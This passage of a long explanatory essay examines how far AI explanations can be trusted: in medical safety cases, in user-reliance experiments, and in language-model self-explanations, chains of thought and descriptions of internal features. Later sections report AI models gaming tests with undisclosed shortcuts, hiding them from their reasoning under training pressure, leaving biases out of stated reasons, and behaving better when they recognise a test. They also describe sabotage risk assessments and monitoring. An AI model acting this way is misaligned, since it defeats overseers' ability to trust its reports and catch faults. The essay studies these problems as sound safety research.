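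Even this calculation assumes that the explanations are faithful, that doctors recognise every bad reason, and that future patients resemble the sample. It also bounds only the rate of bad reasons, and a model can use the right factors but weight them wrongly. Clinicians approved of the inputs that the ventilation network relied on most, but the network put 8% of pairs in the wrong order.

Other methods provide some of what explanations lack.

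| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | How often the system fails on cases like the test cases | Very rare failures and unfamiliar conditions |
| Monitoring in use | That an input looks unlike the training data, so a person or backup system can take over | Dangerous inputs that look normal to the monitor |
| Formal proof | That a stated property holds for every input in a stated range | Whether that property is the one people need |
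| Explanation | Which factors appear to drive decisions, so that experts can judge them | How often the system fails |

Of these methods, only testing directly measures a failure rate before deployment. Monitoring can limit the harm from failures that testers did not anticipate, but Delseny and colleagues cite research in which data from outside the training set received high probabilities from models designed to estimate how typical an input is.

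A formal proof covers cases that nobody has tested. A typical property is local robustness, which holds at an input *x* if

‖*x* − *x′*‖ < δ implies *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*)

for every possible input *x′*. In words, no change smaller than δ alters the system's output *f*. A proof of this for the 78-year-old patient would rule out every small change, while the counterfactual search found only three large ones. But it wouldn't show that the original prediction was right, and someone still has to choose δ and decide how to measure the size of a change. Delseny and colleagues warn that provable limits can also be too conservative to be useful. Jia and colleagues report that some tools can handle networks with millions of neurons.

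The missing specification affects testing and proof more than explanation, because testing and proof need someone to state what counts as a failure. But explanations can suggest what to test, as they did in the COVID-19 study. If a doctor suspects that the ventilation network has learned to recognise preparations for removing the tube, they could ask for separate test results on patients whose sedation and ventilator mode had not yet changed.

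### Explanations in release assessments

Developers of large language models have begun to publish documents that resemble safety cases. Anthropic called its pilot version, from October 2025, a "risk report" because the company was not arguing that it had reached a predetermined level of risk. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the pilot, adds that in related fields the term "safety case" tends to imply rigorous methods and decades of statistics. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by safety engineers, criticises research on AI safety cases for misunderstanding what safety cases are and why other industries use them.

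These assessments examine a model's internals for signs of hidden goals or of behaviour that tests might miss. Lee and colleagues list such "mechanistic" evidence as one of seven families of evidence, alongside test results, expert opinion and formal methods. According to *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the pilot used no such evidence, although Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, also from 2025, has a whole section on it. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" several such methods as practical tools.

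Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) concerns sabotage, in which a model uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them or with the organisation's decisions. Anthropic based its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 on four claims, including that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. The study of the model's internals is one of seven sources of evidence for that claim. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive judgement from them alone, and compared this to neuroscience, which can't yet rule out deception in people.

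Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks on the model. Anthropic thought it likely, though not certain, that they would have found a consistent bad goal that was active in many situations, but did not think they would have found one that was active only in situations they had not studied. Looking inside a model doesn't reveal what it would do with an input that nobody has tried, and doctors who review a sample of predictions face the same limit.

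Anthropic had firmer evidence for some of its other methods because it had tested them on models with planted faults. An automated behavioural audit identified 7 of 10 models that the company had instructed to behave oddly, and in another exercise it rated all four models as less well aligned than normal ones. These models were weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, but the results show how many the audit missed. The same part of the report gives only a verbal estimate for the study of internals.

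Studying a model's internals can also make tests more reliable. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic therefore ran most of its important tests both normally and while trying to suppress internal activity that might lead the model to believe it was being tested. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes similar work on a later model, which looked for signs that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it.

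If a model behaves worse after researchers suppress the internal activity they associate with recognising a test, its original results were probably too favourable, unless the suppression disrupted something else. If its behaviour doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test, or the researchers may have mislabelled the activity.

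A developer might want to make a stronger claim, for example that a model can't commit sabotage without activating a known internal feature that a monitor watches. If switching off the feature in a test model stopped the sabotage, that would support the claim for the kinds of sabotage tested, but it wouldn't show that the model has no other way to commit sabotage.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by one of its models as "very low but not negligible". METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed a separate report on sabotage by the same model and judged that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but that some parts would benefit from more analysis (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026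 Risk Report* (2026). Outsiders could weigh evidence from a model's internals more easily if developers tested the methods used to gather it on models with planted goals and published how many of those goals the methods missed.

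## Do explanations help users catch a system's mistakes?

Many safety arguments depend on a person catching the errors a system still makes. A doctor can disagree with a prediction that a patient is ready to come off a ventilator, and a loan officer can overrule the bank's model. The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

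*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. An explanation that helps users catch a system's mistakes should reduce over-reliance without increasing under-reliance.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Suppose a system advises on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 80 of them. The table shows how three users might respond.

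| User | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Cases decided correctly | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 72 of 80 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 80 | 8 |
| Trusting | 76 of 80 (95%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 80 | 4 |
| Obedient | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 | 0 |

The cautious, trusting and obedient users are all 80% accurate, although the obedient user doesn't look at any of the cases. The cautious user catches twice as many errors as the trusting user but also rejects twice as much correct advice.

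A user is more accurate than the system only if they catch more errors than they reject correct recommendations. This gets harder as systems improve. If the system were right in 99 of 100 cases, someone with the cautious user's habits would, on average, catch 0.4 errors and reject 9.9 correct recommendations.

An explanation can make users' decisions more accurate overall while they catch fewer of the system's errors. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and a cautious user follows 72 of the right ones and overrides eight of the wrong ones. If an explanation makes the user 5 percentage points more likely to follow any recommendation, they follow four more right ones and one more wrong one. Their accuracy rises from 80% to 83%, but they catch seven errors instead of eight. Any explanation that makes people more compliant will have this effect if the system is right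 more than half the time. Researchers therefore need to report separately how often people follow right advice and how often they override wrong advice.

Asking people how much they trust a system doesn't show how much they rely on it. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, or trust it only because it tends to agree with them. Following the advice doesn't prove reliance either, since the user might have made the same decision alone. Many researchers therefore record each user's decision before and after showing the advice. They can then count how often users abandon a wrong answer for correct advice, and how often they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong.

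Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them tested novices. The studies tried many ways of improving reliance, including explanations. Seven reported a positive effect, five a negative one and six no explicit effect.

### Clinicians with a biased adviser

In one of the largest experiments with professionals, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Participants saw each patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely the cause was to be pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

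In six cases, participants also saw a model's ratings. Three sets of ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. Without advice, participants were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how the advice changed that figure, in percentage points.

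| Model | Advice only | Advice and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Advice from the biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Adding heatmaps recovered only about 2 of those points, and this improvement was not statistically significant. The experiment could not rule out a benefit of up to about 7 points, but even that would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without advice.

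According to the University of Michigan, the heatmaps could highlight areas of low bone density, which were irrelevant to the diagnosis, in patients over 80. To infer from this that the model was treating age as evidence of pneumonia, a clinician had to notice that the heatmap was highlighting bone and realise that thin bones are a sign of age. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A sentence such as "This model rates pneumonia as likely in everyone over 80" would have required much less interpretation, but the experiment did not test one.

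### More agreement, few extra catches

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, also find little benefit from adding explanations to a system's advice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles and found that people with explained advice did better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people with unexplained advice. The benefit did not differ significantly between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

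The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. They read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own and 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding a saliency map raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

Since these figures combine right and wrong advice, they don't show whether explanations helped anyone catch a mistake. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced. Participants got advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, and the advice was right in 75% of cases. Some saw only the model's overall verdict, while others also saw one verdict based on the photographs alone and another based on the car's specifications. Half of each group also got written explanations.

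| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All three verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| All three verdicts, explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues report that explanations increased "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 points with one verdict and 3.8 points with three. But they define appropriate reliance as making the correct final decision, so these are gains in accuracy. Across both versions, explanations raised the share of right advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which was not a significant change. People agreed with the advice more often, and since most of it was right, they made more correct decisions.

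Only a quarter of the decisions involved wrong advice, so the estimate of how often participants overrode it is imprecise. The results are compatible with anything from a fall to roughly 32% to a rise to roughly 44%. A small improvement in catching errors is possible, but a large one is unlikely. Participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation, since 75% were correct.

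Showing all three verdicts made people significantly worse at overriding wrong advice. They followed the overall verdict more often when they could see that the other two agreed with each other, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate a correct verdict. When the two disagreed, people's decisions hardly changed.

Fluent writing has a similar effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that was right about 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation GPT-4o wrote in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

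None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy, but extreme persuasion made them take longer to decide. People followed the predictions most often with the neutral explanation, significantly more often than with no explanation. Further analysis suggested that this increase was as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, or in some cases larger. Telling participants after every decision whether they were right did not prevent this. The analysis of wrong predictions was unplanned, so it needs confirmation, but the bar-exam experiment by Correll and colleagues also found that extra material made people follow wrong predictions more often.

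### Explanations that people barely read

Explanations can't help users catch mistakes if users don't read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the system's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. To check their attention, the researchers hid in one explanation an instruction to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases.

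The participants were not careless. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final one, and decisions made in under two seconds were at least as accurate as slower ones. Spillner and colleagues concede that the hidden instruction was a poor test of effort, because in that case the system had agreed with every participant's first choice, which gave them little reason to read on. Participants generally spent about half as long on the final choice when the system agreed with them.

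Users who read explanations closely mainly when they disagree with the system save time, but they rarely examine the mistakes they share with it. Disagreement already warns them that either they or the system is wrong, whereas only the explanation could give them reason to doubt a wrong answer they agree with.

Making people decide before they see a system's advice can reduce over-reliance on it. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment in which this and similar measures worked better than simple explanations, although people liked the measures less.

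### Where explanations have helped

Some studies report that explanations help users without showing that anyone caught an error. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations made clinicians more accurate, but it included only cases in which the advice was correct, so clinicians would have become more accurate just by following the advice more often.

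Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten verbal logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools, each with an answer suggested by a language model. They chose the questions so that six suggestions were right and four were wrong.

| What students saw | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
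|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the model's own explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, a combination that persuasion alone can't produce. They were also the only group to beat the model's 60% accuracy. But each group had only 20 students, and even the best group corrected fewer than half of the wrong answers.

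The same team found no such benefit for visual puzzles, in which people chose the missing panel of a pattern. Among 100 students, those who saw a language model's explanations corrected 16.2% of its wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group with AI help, though the groups did not differ significantly. In a smaller study with 27 students, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the model's answer. Seeing an explanation after that raised their confidence but left their accuracy about the same.

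Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers can easily compare a written argument with a written question, but have to translate the argument into shapes to check it against a visual puzzle. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in their models and explanations, so the researchers can't isolate the cause.

Even an explanation that people can check at a glance may not lead to better decisions. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model that first read the cards and then recommended a move. Some players could see how the model had read the cards, such as its total for their hand, and some of these could also correct its readings.

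Players could find misread cards and kept correcting them throughout the experiment. When the model often misread cards, players who saw its readings but couldn't change them played 81.4% of their moves correctly, compared with 78.1% for those who saw only its advice. Furby and colleagues conclude that the explanations increased agreement with the model without significantly improving accuracy. Correcting the cards often failed to improve the model's recommendation, because the model did not use the cards as a player would.

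### When checking is worth the effort

These results fit the idea that an explanation helps when it makes checking the advice less work than solving the problem again. Suppose a wrong decision costs a bank £50 and its model is wrong in one case out of five. A loan officer who could catch every error would save £10 per application on average. If assessing an application from the beginning takes £15 worth of the officer's time, following the model without checking is cheaper. An explanation that lets the officer check the advice for £4 makes checking worthwhile. If the model were wrong in only one case out of 100, checking would save 50p per application on average, less than the £4 it costs.

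Most feature attributions don't make a system's decisions easier to check. A loan officer who learns that income contributed +1 and debt −0.5 still has to decide whether the applicant will repay. Logical arguments are easier to check, because a reader can often spot an invalid step without solving the whole problem.

An explanation can also help by giving users information they lack. Suppose the loan officer knows that an applicant has moved out of district A, but the bank's records still show the old address. The officer has no reason to think of the address if the system only recommends "refuse", but can spot the error at once if the explanation is "refused because the applicant lives in district A".

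Contrary to Fok and Weld, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation can improve decisions even if it doesn't let people verify the system's advice. A warning that a model is often wrong, for instance, doesn't show whether any single recommendation is right, but it may lead people to make better use of what they know themselves. The example of the old address also supports their argument, since the officer learns only that the model used a false input and still doesn't know whether the applicant will repay.

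### Estimating the value of an explanation in advance

Guo and colleagues propose a test of whether an explanation could improve decisions. Researchers can do much of the test before they run a full experiment. They first specify the possible actions, the facts the decision-maker doesn't know, and a score for each combination. They then imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows all the relevant probabilities and always chooses the action with the highest expected score.

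An explanation is computed from the case's inputs and the system's prediction, so an ideal decision-maker who already has both learns nothing from it. It can help real people only because they miss some of the information in the inputs, so the test measures how much they miss.

Guo and colleagues use the example of a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. Ordering the biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while skipping the biopsy scores 0.5 either way. So a biopsy is worthwhile when the chance of disease is above 50%.

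Suppose 40 of 100 patients have the disease. Based on their records, 50 patients are high-risk, of whom 35 are ill, and 50 are low-risk, of whom 5 are ill. Without explanations, doctors order biopsies for 40 high-risk and 10 low-risk patients, and 29 of these 50 are ill.

| Information available | Best policy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None about individual patients | No biopsies | 0.50 |
| Doctors' decisions | Biopsy everyone the doctors chose | 0.54 |
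| Everything in the records | Biopsy the high-risk half | 0.60 |

The test produces three values:

- The theoretical value is the most that anyone could gain from the information in the case, here 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. If it is close to zero, no explanation can help much, and researchers should choose another task.
- The human-complementary value is the part that people's own decisions don't already capture, here 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06. To estimate it, researchers need a pilot study in which people decide without explanations. They can then calculate how much of the gap a particular explanation could close by itself.
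- The behavioural value is the actual change in people's scores when they receive the explanation, which only an experiment can measure. A gain of 0.01 would be a sixth of what was available in this example.

Guo and colleagues applied the test to two published studies. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect, and they changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The study's researchers could have predicted this result by running the test first.

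In the other study, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews and did poorly without explanations, so there was more room to improve. Showing them heatmaps of important words raised accuracy by 10 points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8. But heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, so most of the benefit may have had nothing to do with the system's reasons. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully. Without a random explanation for comparison, researchers could easily overestimate how much a real one helps.

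So far, the test has accounted for results already known, which is easier than predicting new ones. It also requires cases with known answers. For images or long texts, researchers have to group similar cases before they can estimate the probabilities.

The result also depends on the scoring rule. If the score is plain accuracy, an explanation that makes people more compliant can appear valuable, as it can in the experiments. Suppose instead that a user loses three points for following wrong advice and one for rejecting right advice. The cautious user from the first table then loses 12 × 3 + 8 = 44 points, the trusting user 16 × 3 + 4 = 52 and the obedient user 20 × 3 = 60, although all three are equally accurate.

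## Can language models explain decisions in words that can be trusted?

The bank's rewritten letter left the first applicant nothing to guess, but the person who wrote it could read the model's three weights. A language model can write an equally clear letter about almost any decision, including its own, and then answer questions about it. This kind of explanation seems to leave less for the reader to interpret than any other. But a letter can be clear and sensible even if the reasons it gives had nothing to do with the decision.

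Suppose the bank replaces its loan model with a language model that reads each application and replies "approve" or "refuse". Three kinds of text might explain a refusal:

- A self-explanation is what the model writes when someone asks it to justify its decision.
- Written reasoning, also called a chain of thought, is what the model writes while working towards a decision.
- A feature description is one model's account of what an internal feature of another model represents, such as "mentions of unpaid debt".

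### Predicting a model's next answer

Nobody can look up a language model's true reasons and compare them with its self-explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead tested simulatability, which is how well someone can predict a system's behaviour after reading an explanation. In their example, a model diagnoses heart disease in one patient but not in another who differs only in age. A reader has a good chance of predicting the second result if the model's explanation of the first says how age affected it, but an explanation that mentions only chest pain doesn't help.

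The researchers tested 18 models, the newest from late 2025, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff leaving their jobs, income, a bank's marketing calls and moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. Except in the moral dilemmas, both cases in a pair were real records that differed in at most two features. Some earlier tests had used random words or invented edits, which could produce medically inconsistent patients.

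For each pair, the test had four steps:

1. The model answered the first case and explained its answer.
2. A separate language model, the predictor, saw the first case, the answer and the second case. It predicted how the model would answer the second case.
3. The predictor made another prediction, this time with the explanation as well.
4. The model answered the second case, and the researchers marked both predictions.

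They averaged the results over five predictors and calculated

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%. The predictor was wrong in 30 cases out of 100 and is now wrong in 21, so the explanations removed 30% of its errors, a gain of 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30. A rise from 90% to 93% also gives 0.30. A gain of zero means the explanations did not help, and a negative gain means they misled the predictor.

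All 18 models had a positive gain overall, from 11% to 37%. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
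| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models explained themselves worst, but beyond a modest size, the quality of explanations showed no clear trend, and longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they gave the predictors each model's written reasoning instead of its explanation.

An explanation counted as highly misleading if every predictor that read it got the second answer wrong. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight on and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that going straight on would kill the women. The principle still required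 going straight on, but the model swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar on the same question. Both of GPT-5.2's choices fit a rule of sparing the women, which its explanation didn't mention.

GPT-5.2's explanation is self-contained, because anyone can apply its principle to the second case without asking what it means. But it supported a confident, wrong prediction about that case, where a vaguer explanation would have left the reader unsure.

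Explanations were least useful overall for the moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Some models' explanations of the dilemmas made the predictors worse, and Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30.4%. The other data give little sign that models hide their social biases. When models predicted people's incomes, highly misleading explanations were more common if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues think that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

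Part of the remaining error comes from models that answer inconsistently, which no explanation could make predictable. The researchers estimated that this inconsistency limited the possible gain to 78% for one model, Qwen 3 32B, and 91% for another, Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were about 35%, so most of what the predictors got wrong was predictable in principle.

### How much comes from self-knowledge?

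A plausible explanation might help a predictor even if it described a different model's reasons. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had given for the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
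| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better than another model's in every family, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The differences are statistically clear, but the other models' explanations still provided between 88% and 95% of the gain. So most of what the predictors learned was available from a model that could only guess at the first model's reasons.

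That changes what the gain is evidence of, but the explanations could still be true. If two models weigh a patient's symptoms the same way, one model's account of its reasons is roughly true of the other. Predictors that saw no explanation also tended to expect too many changes. When a model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a different one 17–39% of the time, and explanations reduced this to 12–20%. Some of the gain may have come from correcting this tendency, which a sensible explanation from any source could do.

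The more accurate predictors also gained less from the explanations. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash improved by about 5 percentage points, while the three weaker predictors improved by 11 or 12. An expert assessor who can already predict a model's behavior may learn even less from its explanations.

### People gain confidence more than accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test on people as well as models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They used yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Predictors saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a variation, first without an explanation and then with one.

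With explanations, a weaker predictor model improved by about 30 percentage points on average, and a stronger one by about 15. The 28 human participants, who saw explanations by the older model GPT-4, improved only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions across 700 questions. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The human study was small, and participants always saw the version without an explanation first, so some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the same question twice. The comparison with models is also rough, because the models could decline to guess and may have improved partly by guessing more often. Still, on the questions that people also answered, the model predictor agreed with them only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Gains measured with model predictors, like those Mayne and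 colleagues found, are therefore a poor guide to how much a human reader would learn.

The participants' notes show when explanations helped and when they misled. One explanation mentioned a programme offering eligible students free or cheaper school lunches, and a participant correctly applied that condition to the next question. Another explanation compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this comparison as a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. Some participants had predicted correctly until they read such a detail, so persuasive text can mislead people about the system as well as about the case it is advising on.

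### Reasons that never reach the page

The reasoning a model writes before answering seems more trustworthy than a justification it writes afterwards, because the model may need the reasoning to reach the answer. If a problem is too hard to solve in one step, the model has to solve part of it in the written steps. But Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Biases in the Blind Spot* that the reasoning can be necessary for an answer without containing everything that influenced it.

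One study looked for influences that language models leave out of their written reasoning. Seven models made hiring, lending and university admissions decisions. Another language model read a few of the applications, without seeing the decisions, and suggested characteristics that might matter. For each characteristic, a program then made two versions of each application, one with it and one without, and recorded how often the decision changed. The program reported a characteristic if its effect was statistically significant and the deciding model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

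In one example, Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It refused one because of the debt-to-income ratio. It approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Over 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases in which the decision changed.

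Either piece of reasoning would satisfy a loan officer who read it alone. Debt is an acceptable reason for refusing a loan, and nothing in the text suggests that a sentence about religion determined the decision. The applicant might waste months paying off debts that were not the reason for the refusal.

The search also found that some models favoured women or applicants with names associated with Black Americans, and that others responded to fluency in Spanish or formality of writing, all without citing these characteristics. The effects in hiring were about 3 to 5 percentage points. Not all of these influences are unfair, since a job may require Spanish. More often, a characteristic was excluded because the model did cite it, so the written reasoning was still useful. However, the researchers counted a characteristic as cited even if the model dismissed it as "not a factor", so the search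 would have missed a model that wrote this about religion while favouring one faith.

An assessor might instead look for bias in the reasoning. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning correlated with bias in the answers at less than 0.6. Biased reasoning is therefore a warning sign, but a model can reach biased decisions through reasoning that looks fair.

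### How training can separate words from reasons

The gap between a model's words and its reasons can also grow during training. Developers often train a model by giving it a score for each attempt at a task and reinforcing whatever scores well. Models sometimes learn to take shortcuts, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem, and they may describe the shortcut openly in their written reasoning. The obvious remedy is to subtract points when they do:

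score = points for the task − penalty for mentioning a shortcut

Suppose the task is worth 10 points and an honest attempt succeeds half the time. The penalty is 6.

| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tries to solve the problem | 5 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Takes a shortcut and doesn't mention it | 10 |

The penalty makes open cheating score lower than honest work, as the developer intended, but silent cheating still scores highest. Some attempts will happen to include a shortcut without mentioning it, and training makes such attempts more common, even if the model never plans to deceive.

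Google found a similar effect in a real training run, which its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

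Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run while its mentions of them fell, so an assessor who counted only mentions would have wrongly concluded that the behaviour had improved greatly. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without visible reasoning for the training to act on, which suggests that training pressure on the reasoning caused the fall. The figures come from a single small run that was not part of any production model. At the end of the run, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained worth reading.

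The finding matters when comparing two versions of a model. If the bank's model often mentions applicants' addresses and its successor never does, the bank may have removed the address's influence or only the mention of it. The text is the same in both cases, so an assessor needs to know whether the developer trained the model on the content of its reasoning. Newer models also do more of their work without visible reasoning, so assessors have less to read.

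### Descriptions of a model's internal features

Describing what happens inside a model might reveal reasons that the model doesn't write down. Language models can now write labels like the one an engineer gave "feature 212", and researchers test these labels by checking whether predictions based on them are correct.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses a common method to score a description of a feature. A second model, called a simulator, is given the description and predicts how active the feature will be on each word of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity. Suppose the feature's activity on the words "lives in district A now" is 0, 0, 8, 2 and 0. From the description "the word 'district'", a simulator might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, so the description is a good guide to when the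 feature is active, at least in this phrase.

A high correlation doesn't show what the feature does. The bank's model might register every mention of a district and never use it in a decision. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) therefore describes three kinds of test. One generates new texts from a feature's description and checks whether they activate the feature, which penalises descriptions that are too broad. If a feature responds only to unpaid debts, "money" would do badly because many texts about money don't mention unpaid debts. Another checks whether the description fits texts known to activate the feature, which penalises descriptions that are too narrow. "Unpaid mortgages" would do badly because it doesn't cover texts about unpaid overdrafts.

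In the third kind of test, researchers strengthen the feature, then remove it, and have the model continue random text each time. Another language model judges whether the description matches the difference between the continuations. This test comes closest to showing what an assessor wants to know, because a feature that has no effect when strengthened or removed is unlikely to be the reason for a refusal. But it tests the feature's general effect on the model's writing, so someone would still have to repeat it on the refused application.

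More recent methods describe a model's whole internal state at some point in a text, not only a single feature. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reviews them. Some researchers train a model to answer questions about an internal state, using questions whose answers they already know from the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models without any known answers. The first turns the internal state into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the state from the description alone:

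internal state → description → rebuilt state

Both models score higher when the rebuilt state is closer to the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that the descriptions became more informative as the rebuilding improved. Nobody chooses the topics in advance, so the method can also bring up concepts that researchers had not thought of, which an engineer needs when looking for an unsuspected fault.

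The weakness is that the score depends on how the second model interprets the description, and people may read it differently. If the first model wrote "dogs" whenever the text was a baking recipe, and the second learned to rebuild the state for baking from that word, both would score well but the description would mislead human readers.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested whether training prevents this. When models started out writing implausible descriptions, training raised the share of plausible ones only from 0.08% to 0.7%. When they started out writing more plausible descriptions, training lowered the share from 21% to 7.6%. The post calls descriptions "plausible" instead of "true" because nobody knows what the internal state represents.

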